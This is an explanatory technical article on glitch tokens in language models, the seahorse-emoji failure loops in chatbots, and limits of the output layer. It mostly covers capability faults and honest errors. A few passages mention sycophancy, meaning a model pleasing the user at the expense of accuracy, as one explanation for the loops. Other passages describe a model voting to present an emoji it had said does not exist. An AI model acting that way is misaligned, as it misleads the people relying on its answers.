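If a model has separate input and output embedding tables, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. A rare token's embedding therefore stays near its random starting value, or drifts towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. Either way, the embedding holds almost no information about what the string means or which letters it contains. A request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" then resembles a request to repeat a blank, which would explain replies such as "I can't hear you".

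The output side works differently, because every training step affects every row of the unembedding matrix. In plain gradient descent, the change to the row wᵢ of token i is

Δwᵢ = η · (yᵢ − pᵢ) · h

Here h is the hidden state, pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, yᵢ is 1 if that token came next and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. A token that never comes next always has yᵢ = 0, so each step pushes its row away from the current hidden state. All unused tokens receive similar pushes, so Land and Bartolo expect the rows for these tokens to end up pointing in a similar direction. They suggest that the model can also learn a constant component of the residual stream that gives all these tokens very low scores.

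As a result, the model may fail to write a token even when its hidden state points straight at the token's row. A logit is a dot product, so it depends on the length of the row as well as its direction. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens with rows of two numbers each, and the hidden state h = (3, 0):

| Token | Row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | (1, 0) | 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3 | 4.7% |
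| " distribute" | (2, 1) | 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6 | 95.2% |
| " dog" | (−1, 2) | 3 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −3 | 0.01% |

The hidden state points in exactly the same direction as the first row and is about 27 degrees away from the second. " distribute" still gets a much higher score because its row is longer.

The model could select the glitch token with a different hidden state. With h = (1, −3), the three logits are 1, −1 and −7. But to learn to aim away from " distribute", the model would need training text in which " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes next. (Some other tokens cannot win with any hidden state, for purely geometric reasons.)

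In the smallest GPT-2, several glitch tokens have a row whose dot product with another token's row is higher than with itself. However, the model doesn't write that other token when asked for the glitch token, so the higher dot product cannot fully explain what it writes instead.

The input and output faults can also occur separately. Jamba, a 2024 model from AI21, has a special token that marks the start of a text, which a model reads constantly but never has to predict. Land and Bartolo found clear signs that Jamba had seen this token in training, but the highest probability it ever gave to writing the token was about 10⁻⁸.

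Rumbelow and Watkins found that GPT-3 sometimes wrote "Dragonbound" when they asked it to repeat a different glitch token, but always answered "Deity" when they asked it to repeat " Dragonbound" itself. GPT-3 could evidently write the string, perhaps from smaller tokens, so the problem must have started when it read the " Dragonbound" token.

### Detection from the weights

Rumbelow and Watkins had to query models tens of thousands of times to get their list of glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo developed a faster method that looks for suspicious vectors, then checks the most suspicious ones with prompts.

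They first remove tokens that ordinary text can never produce. To find these, they convert each token to text and tokenize the text again. If a different id comes back, the token is unreachable. They also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character, since they could not put these into a prompt automatically.

For models with separate input and output tables, they rank the remaining tokens by the length of their embeddings, because weight decay leaves unused ones near zero. In models with tied weights, where one table does both jobs, the output updates keep changing every row, so Land and Bartolo use direction instead. They average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved entries, to get a reference vector u, and compute each token's cosine distance from it:

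distance(i) = 1 − (wᵢ · u) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance means that the token's row points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

They then test the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens with three prompts that make repetition very likely. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows many identical trials with the token. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1 percent in all three prompts.

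Because OLMo's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could check their indicators against how often each token occurred in training, and the two were closely related. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens. Of the 191 that met the criterion, 175 were in the top 2 percent by indicator.

These are some of their counts for other models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
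|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. The Qwen count is probably too low, because 83 percent of the Qwen tokens tested were confirmed and others probably lie just below the cut-off. The 1 percent threshold is also strict, and Land and Bartolo note that some tokens above it can still cause wrong answers.

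The method needs access to a model's weights, so closed models could only be tested with prompts. Each prompt gave the model a list of strings in Python code to reformat without changing any of the strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the suspect strings wrong. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with its own glitch tokens, many apparently from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 failed on some strings, but none of the candidates caused failures in the Claude 3 models, which use a different tokenizer.

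### Detection from uncertainty and from the output matrix

A short embedding is only an indirect sign of trouble. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. They ask the model to repeat a token t, supply the start of the reply, and compute the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H(t) = − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one token and high when it spreads its probability over many.

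Computing H for every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts at one token c and considers only its 32 nearest neighbours among the embeddings. It estimates their entropies from the slope of H at c:

H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c)

The vectors eₜ and e_c are the two embeddings. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimated entropy, moves to the one with the highest true entropy, and repeats. A token counts as a glitch if the model's first choice is a different token in all three test prompts.

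Wu and colleagues ran GlitchMiner on ten models from 2023 and 2024. Among the first 2,000 tokens it tested, it found an average of 980 glitch tokens, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method. Much of that lead comes from Llama 2, where GlitchMiner found 532 and the older method found 186. On Llama 3.1 8B, the older method had found more glitch tokens after 1,000 tokens (664 to 568), but fewer after 2,000.

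Searching by entropy could, at least in principle, miss glitch tokens that a model gets wrong with confidence. ChatGPT, for example, always gave the same wrong answer, "distribute", for " SolidGoldMagikarp". When a model is confident in a wrong word, its prediction has low entropy, so GlitchMiner would put such a token near the end of its queue.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, goes back to the weights and does not run the model at all. The method splits the unembedding matrix by singular value decomposition, W = U S Vᵀ, which finds the main directions along which the rows vary. It then scores each token v by how strongly its row takes part in these directions:

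WPS(v) = Σₖ Sₖ · |Uᵥₖ|

Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the mean are candidates. The score sums the absolute values of the coordinates of the token's row after a rotation, so a short row gets a low score. The method therefore closely resembles Land and Bartolo's measurement of embedding lengths, but applied to the output side.

In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the score flagged 9,819 candidates, or 4.9 percent of the vocabulary. They include many strings from Chinese lottery spam and a Chinese token meaning roughly "plant encyclopedia", which users had reported as a glitch token. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lowest-scoring tokens include the everyday Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". Miyashita has not yet compared the candidates with a labelled list of glitch tokens, so nobody knows how many are false alarms.

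The main directions can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent one favours words with the long s, which English printers stopped using around 1800. Miyashita concludes that Google trained the model on a great deal of old text. But Land and Bartolo found many long-s tokens among the under-trained ones in the first Gemma models. Since the rows for unused tokens all drift in a similar direction, a tight cluster of long-s tokens could equally mean that the model saw very few of them.

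### How common glitch tokens are in recent models

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models, including some from 2026. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three. By this standard, 11.9 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 13.8 percent of Gemma 4 31B's are glitch tokens.

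These shares are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1 percent, mostly because of the definition. Three studies tested closely related versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Study | A token is a glitch if | Glitch tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Its probability stays below 1% in three repetitive prompts | 556 of 2,540 tested |
| Wu and colleagues | The model's first choice is another token in three prompts | 1,164 of 2,000 tested |
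| Tang and colleagues | The model fails to repeat it exactly | 11,733 of 128,256 |
| Tang and colleagues | The model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 of 128,256 |

The last definition includes ordinary trouble with letters, which also affects well-trained tokens. Tang and colleagues found that 15 to 29 percent of their glitch tokens failed only the character-count test. Even the repetition test probably flags many fragments like "bsite", because models tend to complete or correct them.

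Still, repetition failures are common in recent models, affecting 6.8 percent of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B, 7.9 percent in GLM-4.7-Flash and 8.3 percent in Gemma 4 31B. It is unclear how many of these tokens are as badly under-trained as " SolidGoldMagikarp", because Tang and colleagues did not measure how often the tokens occurred in training.

The evidence for closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues also name GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but they cite only user posts on a developer forum and the website LessWrong.

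### Repair by splitting the token differently

The surest remedy is to prevent the mismatch. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Most repairs to a finished model change its internals. Fan, Li and Li (2026) add small trainable components in *GlitchCleaner* and report that this repairs 86.88 percent of glitch tokens on average.

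GlitchPatch changes the token ids that the model receives without changing the model. A string can usually be split into tokens in several ways, so GlitchPatch can encode the same text with better-trained tokens.

Tang and colleagues first tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merge rules that create them. This repaired 41 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B but broke 6.5 percent of the normal ones, so the total number of glitch tokens rose. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" using the glitch token "rastructure". Without that step, "Infrastructure" splits into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on it.

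GlitchPatch therefore keeps the tokenizer's rules and prepares a separate replacement for each glitch token:

1. It considers the ways to write the token's bytes with normal tokens from the vocabulary, adding at most eight tokens.
2. It ranks these sequences by how often their tokens, and pairs of neighbouring tokens, fail a few quick tests, and keeps the best eight.
3. It tries each of the eight in full prompts. A sequence must pass three basic tests of repetition, spelling and length, and then gets a score from twelve more.
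4. It checks the winner with four new prompts. If the winner fails any of them, the original token stays.

With the default settings, the score in step 3 is

U = F/12 − 2 · R/M − 0.02 · A/8

F is the number of previously failed tests that the model now passes, R is the number of previously passed tests that it now fails, M is the number of tests it passed with the original token, and A is the number of added tokens. The factor of 2 increases the penalty for failing tests the model previously passed.

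When a user's text contains a glitch token, the finished system replaces it with the stored sequence before the model runs. All other token ids stay unchanged, so a prompt without glitch tokens gives the same result as before.

Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10 percent of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5 to 91.0 percent. GlitchCleaner repaired 70.73 percent in the same comparison, well below the figure Fan and colleagues report from their own tests.

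The 85 percent figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because GlitchPatch chooses its replacements by testing repetition, spelling and length, and the final evaluation measures the same three skills with different wording. Tang and colleagues also tested five of the models on other tasks, using 2,000 glitch tokens per model. The models had to answer questions about the thing a token names, copy text word for word, and complete names in code. Average accuracy rose substantially, from 45.2 to 67.8 percent, but about a third of the answers were still wrong.

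The choice of pieces strongly affects how many glitch tokens are repaired. A fixed rule that replaces each glitch token with its single characters or bytes repairs only 48 to 54 percent of them in three of the models, compared with 85 to 89 percent for GlitchPatch. Evidently the model needs pieces that it can combine into something it learned in training, and seeing every letter is not enough.

GlitchPatch also helps to locate the fault, because it changes only what the model reads and leaves the unembedding matrix as it was. If a weak output row were the main obstacle, new input ids would help only where the model could write the string with other tokens. Byte-level models can nearly always do that, so a weak row need not stop them from writing a string they can identify from the input. In most of these cases, the poor input vector therefore seems to contribute more to the failure.

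Retokenization cannot repair the 5 percent of glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B that are single bytes or other short units, because no combination of normal tokens can replace them.

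## The seahorse emoji and other characters that do not exist

Many models seem to represent a seahorse emoji internally without difficulty, unlike a glitch token. They fail to output it because Unicode has no such character.

### The loops of September 2025

The question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" was enough to set off the failure. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first known example to October 8, 2024, when an X user posted a fragmented and incoherent answer from ChatGPT. The post got eight likes in a year. On September 6, 2025, another user posted a similar screenshot, which got more than 16,000 likes. People then began trying the question on other chatbots.

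Tangermann collected several of the answers in *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*. In one, ChatGPT began with "Yes" and a tropical fish emoji, then listed ten sea animals and a horse's head. Next it called a unicorn the official seahorse emoji, took that back, and ended with a dragon. In another, GPT-5 gave a unicorn as its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", followed by the words "stop brain". Another user's ChatGPT went through hundreds of emoji without finding a seahorse.

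Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a unicorn and then a wave, and correctly labeled each a mistake. It also wrote that it does not display emoji reliably, but still wrote that the standard set definitely included a seahorse.

Some other models failed without looping. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a small test that appeared within days of the September post, includes an answer in which Qwen2.5 7B presents a wrong emoji and never corrects it. In another SeahorseBench run, the same model answered that no specific seahorse emoji exists. In a single reply, Mistral Small 3.2 answered yes, presented a unicorn, called it a unicorn, and then wrote that Unicode has no dedicated seahorse. In a third set of SeahorseBench answers, however, Kimi K2 looped before giving the right answer with an invented detail.

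### What Unicode contains

Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) confirms that Unicode has never approved a seahorse emoji. The early Japanese phone emoji sets, including SoftBank's from 1997 and NTT DoCoMo's from 1999, didn't have one either. Unicode declined the last serious proposal to add one, which it received in 2018.

Many people nevertheless remember the emoji, often in detail, as a small seahorse with a curled tail, usually facing left. Emojipedia treats this as a case of the Mandela effect, a false memory shared by many people. The name comes from the widespread belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

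A seahorse character did once exist on the Toshiba Rupo JW 95F, a Japanese word processor from 1988. Matt Sephton, who researches the history of emoji, found it in the machine's manual and describes the discovery in *Long time no sea* (2026). It is fifth among the zodiac animals, where the dragon should be, and the Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". Few of the people who remember a seahorse emoji can have used this machine, so it is an unlikely source of the memory. The character never entered Unicode, so a language model cannot output it.

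Unicode still has no seahorse emoji. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji 18.0 Alpha Repertoire* covers the emoji approved for the version planned for September 2026. The new ones include a monarch butterfly, a pickle and a lighthouse.

### Writing an emoji in stages

Most emoji take four bytes in UTF-8. These are the bytes of some that chatbots offered as seahorses:

| Emoji | Bytes |
|---|---|
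| Tropical fish | F0 9F 90 A0 |
| Horse face | F0 9F 90 B4 |
| Dragon | F0 9F 90 89 |
| Unicorn | F0 9F A6 84 |
| Squid | F0 9F A6 91 |
| Wave | F0 9F 8C 8A |

A very common emoji may have its own token, but byte-level models write many others as several tokens. Almost every pictorial emoji begins with the bytes F0 9F, so byte-pair encoding usually merges them into one token. The tropical fish emoji may then take three tokens: F0 9F, 90 and A0.

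The model therefore chooses the emoji in stages. The first token only commits it to writing an emoji. This is not yet an error, because if Unicode ever adds a seahorse, its bytes will very probably start the same way. The next byte narrows the choice to a block of 64 code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. These blocks have little to do with meaning. For example, the horse and unicorn emojis are in different blocks mainly because Unicode added the unicorn years later.

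Once the model has written F0 9F 90, only 64 final bytes give a valid character. Unicode has assigned all 64 to animals or things from animals, such as paw prints or a shell, but none to a seahorse. Whichever of them the model writes, the reader will see the wrong picture, and the model cannot delete the bytes it has already written.

Models can write long emoji sequences, so length isn't what stops them from writing a seahorse emoji. The polar bear emoji, for example, takes thirteen bytes and has four parts: a bear, an invisible joining character, a snowflake and a code that specifies a colour picture. Unicode could have defined a seahorse as a horse joined to a wave, but it hasn't, so that sequence would normally appear as a horse next to a wave.

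### From "seahorse plus emoji" to a fish

The best-known explanation is AI researcher Theia Vogel's blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, which applies the logit lens to the problem. The failure happens after the model has written something like "there is a seahorse emoji:" and has to produce the character. In Vogel's account, the model's layers build a hidden state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", just as they combine "horse" with "emoji" before a horse emoji. The output layer can turn the horse combination into the right bytes, but it has to select something for the seahorse combination even though no right bytes exist.

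The blog entry *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation, which it credits to Brian Huang. According to Huang, the vector for an emoji could in principle be anything, but in practice it is roughly the vector for a thing plus the vector for "emoji", as in word2vec. Word2vec is an older method of learning word vectors in which adding and subtracting vectors often gives meaningful results.

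An invented example shows why the substitutes tend to be fish and horses. Suppose each emoji is a single token whose row has three coordinates, for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji". The hidden state for a seahorse emoji is h = (3, 3, 3).

| Token | Row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish | (1, 0, 1) | 6 | 38.5% |
| Horse face | (0, 1, 1) | 6 | 38.5% |
| Unicorn | (0, 0.8, 1) | 5.4 | 21.1% |
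| Taxi | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.9% |

A seahorse token with the row (1, 1, 1) would have a logit of 9 and a probability of 88.5 percent. Without that token, the fish and the horse tie for the highest logit because each matches two of the three coordinates. The model draws its tokens at random, so it may write a fish on one attempt and a unicorn on the next, even if the hidden state stays the same.

The account fits the transcripts well, since nearly all the substitutes are sea creatures, horses or horse-like animals. But the choice of substitutes alone would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the word "seahorse" in the question makes related emoji more likely and the model never forms a combined concept. The two explanations are hard to distinguish with the lens because its output is only tokens, and a state that favours "sea", "horse" and the first bytes of an emoji could hold one concept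 or three separate associations.

Activation patching could test whether this state causes the wrong emoji. Researchers could copy the hidden state from just before the model attempts the seahorse emoji into a prompt about the horse emoji. If the model then wrote tropical fish and unicorn emoji instead of horses, the copied state would be at least part of the cause.

### Why the model keeps trying

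After a model writes the bytes of a fish emoji, it receives them as input, like any other text. This is its first sign of the error. Until then, the hidden state before a missing emoji may look much like the one before a real emoji. In the transcripts, models often correctly identify the emoji they wrote. Claude Sonnet 4 called its unicorn a unicorn and its wave a wave, so it was processing its input correctly.

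The text now contains a claim that the seahorse emoji exists, followed by a different emoji. The model may continue without mentioning the mismatch, as Qwen2.5 7B did in one run, or conclude that there is no seahorse emoji. It may also describe the wrong emoji as its own mistake and try again, but the next attempt fails for the same reason.

Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen, whose explanation Know Your Meme summarises, thinks statements followed by corrections are very common in training data, so "actually, correction" becomes the most likely continuation after a wrong emoji. This could explain why the model tries again, which the missing bytes alone can't explain. He also suspects that the question triggers ChatGPT's mode without reasoning or web search.

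He thinks the trouble starts when the tokenizer splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse". That part is doubtful, because models combine the pieces of split words all the time, and the chatbots in these transcripts wrote sensibly about seahorses in every other respect.

Tangermann attributes the loops to sycophancy, a tendency to please the user rather than be accurate. Sycophancy does not easily explain the response to a user who asks whether the emoji exists, because that question does not push for a yes. It fits requests such as "show me the seahorse emoji" better, because they assume the emoji exists.

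### Missing character or false belief

Commentators disagree about why models fail on the seahorse emoji. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) treats the case as a vocabulary gap, in which the model has a concept but no output for it. The alternative explanation is that the model wrongly represents Unicode as including a seahorse emoji. If it correctly represented that no such emoji exists, it would answer "No" when asked about one and would not try to write it.

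The first error in most transcripts is answering "Yes" when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists, which is strong evidence that a gap in the vocabulary is not the whole explanation. "Yes" and "No" are both in the vocabulary, and a model can give either answer without writing an emoji. By the standard of faithfulness set out earlier, "Yes" may faithfully express a hidden state that is wrong about Unicode.

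Some chatbots answered correctly in 2025. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Google's Gemini and Meta AI both said the emoji had never existed, while GPT-5 looped and Claude did little better. Tangermann got a correct answer from Google's AI Mode, a search product that runs on Gemini. The systems that answered correctly had no seahorse character to output either, so its absence isn't enough to cause a loop.

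These answers are weaker evidence of what the models had learned in training. Gemini and Meta AI also showed knowledge of the blog post on the phenomenon, which was recent, so they had probably found it through web search. A system that has just retrieved a statement that there is no seahorse emoji can repeat it, regardless of what it learned in training. Gemini could also fail. According to Know Your Meme, on September 13, 2025, a user posted a Gemini answer from a Discord chat that described itself as "a prison for emojis".

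A false belief only partly explains the error. It accounts for the "Yes", but the fish emoji that follows comes from the output layer. A person with the same belief would look through the emoji keyboard, find no seahorse and send nothing. A model that answers immediately has no keyboard to check, so it can detect the problem only after the wrong emoji is part of its answer.

"Belief" may also suggest something more stable than what these models have. One user reported that ChatGPT sensibly explained why language models think the emoji exists, then added as a fun fact that Unicode really has one and began to loop. In another user's transcript, Claude 4 offered a unicorn and an octopus and concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it again said there was one. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the models have competing associations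 and that the wording of the conversation determines which one prevails.

*PhantomBench* (2026) offers more systematic evidence that wording matters. It tested models on invented terms and entities. The models made something up 33.4 percent of the time when asked what such a thing meant, and wrongly accepted it 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed. Rates varied widely between models, from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3. A request for the seahorse emoji resembles the first kind of question because it presupposes that the emoji exists.

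### Where the belief comes from

*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Vogel about why models believe a seahorse emoji exists. Models may have learned this from the many people who express the belief online. Or people and models may have reached it separately by generalising from the many other sea animals in Unicode, since the fish, octopus, squid, crab and dolphin emojis make a seahorse a reasonable guess.

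The timing slightly favours generalisation. Know Your Meme dates the wave of posts about a remembered seahorse emoji to October 2024, the same month ChatGPT's odd answers first appeared, so those posts came too late to have shaped the model people were already using. Older discussions, including any about the 2018 proposal, could still have shaped it.

If models accept the seahorse emoji because they generalise from real emoji, they should also accept other plausible but nonexistent emoji that nobody claims to remember. Researchers could test this by asking models about a list of animals that have no emoji and counting how often each is mentioned online as if it had one. If models accept the unmentioned animals nearly as often as the seahorse, they can make this error without learning it from people's false memories.

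A test that asks models about nonexistent emoji also needs real ones, preferably obscure. *PhantomBench* found that models that often decline to answer questions about invented things also tend to decline questions about real ones. A model that correctly denies that a seahorse emoji exists may just be inclined to deny the existence of any unfamiliar emoji.

### Experiments that would separate the two explanations

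An experiment could better separate the two explanations by changing either what the model can write or what it accepts as true, while holding the other fixed. Telling the model that there is no seahorse emoji and asking again would be less informative, because it would probably answer "No", which is consistent with both explanations.

| Test | If the missing output drives the loop | If the false belief drives the loop |
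|---|---|---|
| Take a model that reliably denies the emoji and force its answer to begin "Here is the seahorse emoji:" | It writes a wrong animal and keeps trying | It may write one wrong animal, then states that no such emoji exists |
| Tell an older model, truthfully, that Unicode has added a pickle emoji, and ask for it | It writes something like a cucumber and loops | It has no false belief about Unicode, so it should not loop |
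| Add a working seahorse token to a model that loops | It writes the token and stops | It writes the token and stops |

The pickle test is the most informative because it separates a false belief about Unicode from the inability to produce a character, which always occur together in the seahorse case. The pickle emoji exists, but a model trained before 2026 is unlikely to have learned its bytes. If the model looped, that would show that a loop doesn't require a false belief about Unicode, and that being unable to produce a character the model accepts as real is enough. The experimenters would have to check that the model had accepted that the emoji exists, and that it had neither learned the bytes nor received them in the prompt.

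The first test separates the cause of the wrong emoji from the cause of the repeated attempts. If a model without the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists writes one fish emoji and then stops, the output layer explains the wrong emoji, and the false belief explains why other models keep trying. This is the most likely result, judging by the transcripts, in which models repeat after failed attempts that the emoji exists.

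Both explanations predict the same result in the third test, so the test cannot distinguish them. It could still check the account of the output layer. If the hidden state holds "seahorse plus emoji", adding an output row that points in the direction of that sum should give the new token the highest score without retraining the layers below. The new token would also need a suitable input embedding. Without one, the model might write the token correctly and then misread it, as with a glitch token.

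### Learning from its own outputs

Vogel also speculates that reinforcement learning may help models with this kind of error. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In standard pre-training, the model instead predicts each next token in a fixed collection of text, and its own predictions never become part of the input.

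Pre-training gives a model little opportunity to discover that it can't write a seahorse emoji. People who write about the emoji can't type it either, so the text never shows what should follow "here is the seahorse emoji:". The model also doesn't see the fish emoji that it would have written there. Its layers can learn that "horse plus emoji" comes before the bytes of a horse emoji, and nothing corrects them when they extend the pattern to seahorses. During reinforcement learning, the model sees the fish emoji in its own text, and a low score can discourage it from trying again.

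This is plausible, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had both gone through reinforcement learning and still looped. Missing emoji presumably came up rarely, if at all, in their training tasks, and a model learns little about Unicode from being scored on mathematics problems. Rewarding a model for correcting its mistakes could even encourage further attempts, if it gets credit for a correction when the new answer is also wrong.

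Vogel's idea is easy to test on a model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could give each version the same half-finished answers about missing emoji and compare how often it starts to write the emoji and how often it stops after the first wrong one. If reinforcement learning helps by teaching the model about its own output layer, the improvement should extend to missing emoji that never came up in training.

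### Loops on other prompts

The evidence for similar loops is thin. Know Your Meme records a single screenshot, posted to Reddit on September 8, 2025, in which "Is there a dragonfly emoji?" set off the same behaviour in ChatGPT. The seahorse explanation would predict this, since Unicode has no dragonfly emoji.

If models also fail on many other missing emoji, the seahorse is famous mainly because so many people falsely remembered it and asked models about it. If models handle most missing emoji without trouble, something specific to the seahorse must matter, such as how often people have written that the emoji exists.

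Self-correction loops can also occur when the right answer is an ordinary name or date that the model's vocabulary covers. Some models that reason at length before answering keep correcting themselves over a fact they cannot recall, until they run out of tokens without settling on an answer. As with the seahorse emoji, the model keeps rejecting its candidates and has no better one to offer. This weakens the case for blaming the output layer for the loop, even if the output layer is responsible for the fish emoji.

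### How newer models answer

The company Opper runs polls in which several models answer the same question. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, all six models voted yes, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. In its explanation, Opus 4.5 first produced a squid emoji, labeled it a seahorse, and dated it to Unicode 13.0. It then identified the emoji as a squid and concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji, which contradicted its vote.

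In another Opper poll, all five models, including the 2026 model GPT-5.4, answered that there is no seahorse emoji. GPT-5.4 added that people sometimes use a fish or a dragon instead, which may cause the confusion. Sonar Pro, which searches the web, cited Emojipedia and discussions of the Mandela effect. Like Gemini's answer in 2025, its answer is evidence about search rather than what the model learned in training.

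A model can agree to produce a character while correctly stating that it doesn't exist. In a third Opper poll, one option was to present the seahorse emoji. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that no dedicated seahorse emoji exists, but voted to present it anyway. The poll may have pushed it towards that choice, because the other option was worded "This is not an option", which the model called unhelpful.

These polls can't give an error rate because they record one answer per model, and SeahorseBench had already found that a model's answer could change from run to run. The seahorse has also become a poor test of the general ability because, by 2026, many web pages said that there is no seahorse emoji. A model trained on them can learn that one fact, as chatbots seem to have done with "strawberry".

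## What the output layer can and cannot select

A model cannot write a seahorse emoji because no token or sequence of tokens stands for one. In principle, the output layer can also be unable to select a token that exists, because of the shape of the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from a hidden state of 768 numbers, so any 768 of the logits generally determine the rest.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gave this limit its name. The argument imagines a table A with one row for each possible context and one column for each token, filled with the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities. A model whose hidden states have d dimensions can match the whole table only if

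rank(A) ≤ d + 1

The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a sum of scaled copies of the others. If it exceeds d + 1, the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its layers are. The paper's hypothesis is that natural language has a high rank.

For example, suppose the rows for four words satisfy king + woman = queen + man, as word2vec vectors roughly do. The logits then obey the same equation, so no hidden state can make both "king" and "woman" more likely than both "queen" and "man". If "king" and "woman" each have a logit of 5, the logits of "queen" and "man" add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

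### A token that never comes first

Take a model with a one-dimensional hidden state h and three tokens, whose rows are 1, −1 and 0.2. Their logits are h, −h and 0.2h:

| Row | Logit at h = 2 | Logit at h = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The first token is the most likely whenever h is positive, and the second whenever h is negative. At h = 0 all three are equally likely. The third token is never more likely than both of the others, so greedy decoding never selects it. Random sampling still can, since the third token's probability reaches 33.8 percent at h ≈ 0.2, where the first token's is 39.7 percent.

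The third token loses because its row is a weighted average of the other two: 0.2 = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1). Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If w_t = Σ αᵢwᵢ, with weights αᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, then

w_t · h = Σ αᵢ (wᵢ · h) ≤ maxᵢ (wᵢ · h)

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the other rows. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Some h gives a token a higher score than every other token if and only if the token's row lies outside this hull.

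Su Jianlin (2022), in *Does Your Language Model Have "Unpredictable Words"?*, gives a two-dimensional example in which a token with row (1, 1) can never rank first because four other tokens have rows (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Su also notes that this cannot happen if all the rows are distinct and have the same norm, because setting h equal to a token's row then always ranks that token first. The rows in real models vary in norm, so they lack this guarantee.

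Some models add a fixed bias to each logit, which can make it possible to select a token that otherwise could never be selected. With a bias of 0.5, the third token in the table has the highest logit whenever h lies between about −0.42 and 0.625. A bias can also keep a token from being selected. If the first token had a bias of −5 and the others had none, it would have the highest logit only when h exceeded 6.25, and the model's layers might never produce a value that large.

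### Searches in real models

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that the output layer can never rank first. The researchers who raised the problem in 2020 had found evidence of it in small language models, but their test was approximate and caught only 68 percent of the affected tokens when compared with an exact method in ten dimensions. The effect had also begun to fade by 200 dimensions.

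Grivas and colleagues wanted a definite answer for every token, so they combined a fast search with a slow exact test:

1. Start with h equal to the token's own row.
2. If another token wins, reflect h across the boundary where the two tokens tie, so that the target now beats that rival.
3. Repeat until the target comes first, or give up after 2,500 steps.
4. For the tokens that remain, use linear programming to find a suitable h or prove that none exists.

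Grivas and colleagues found no unselectable tokens in the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT. The fast search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had some unselectable tokens, all from one family with 512 dimensions and bias terms. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled strings, and only two were word stems, "erecti" and most of a Russian word for "preliminary". Grivas and colleagues judged the problem harmless because the models could write the same text with other tokens.

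A hidden state that matches a glitch token's own row may select another token. But in the version of GPT-2 that Grivas and colleagues tested, every token in the vocabulary has some hidden state that selects it. Their search did not test whether the layers ever produce those states.

These models are old and small, and today's vocabularies are often several times larger than GPT-2's. But the room in a space grows very quickly with its number of dimensions, so the larger vocabularies are less of a concern. Grivas and colleagues found that with 10,000 random rows, they would expect no unselectable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. Su similarly notes that 40,000 rows are not crowded in 200 dimensions, even though four rows are crowded in two.

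### Which rankings are possible

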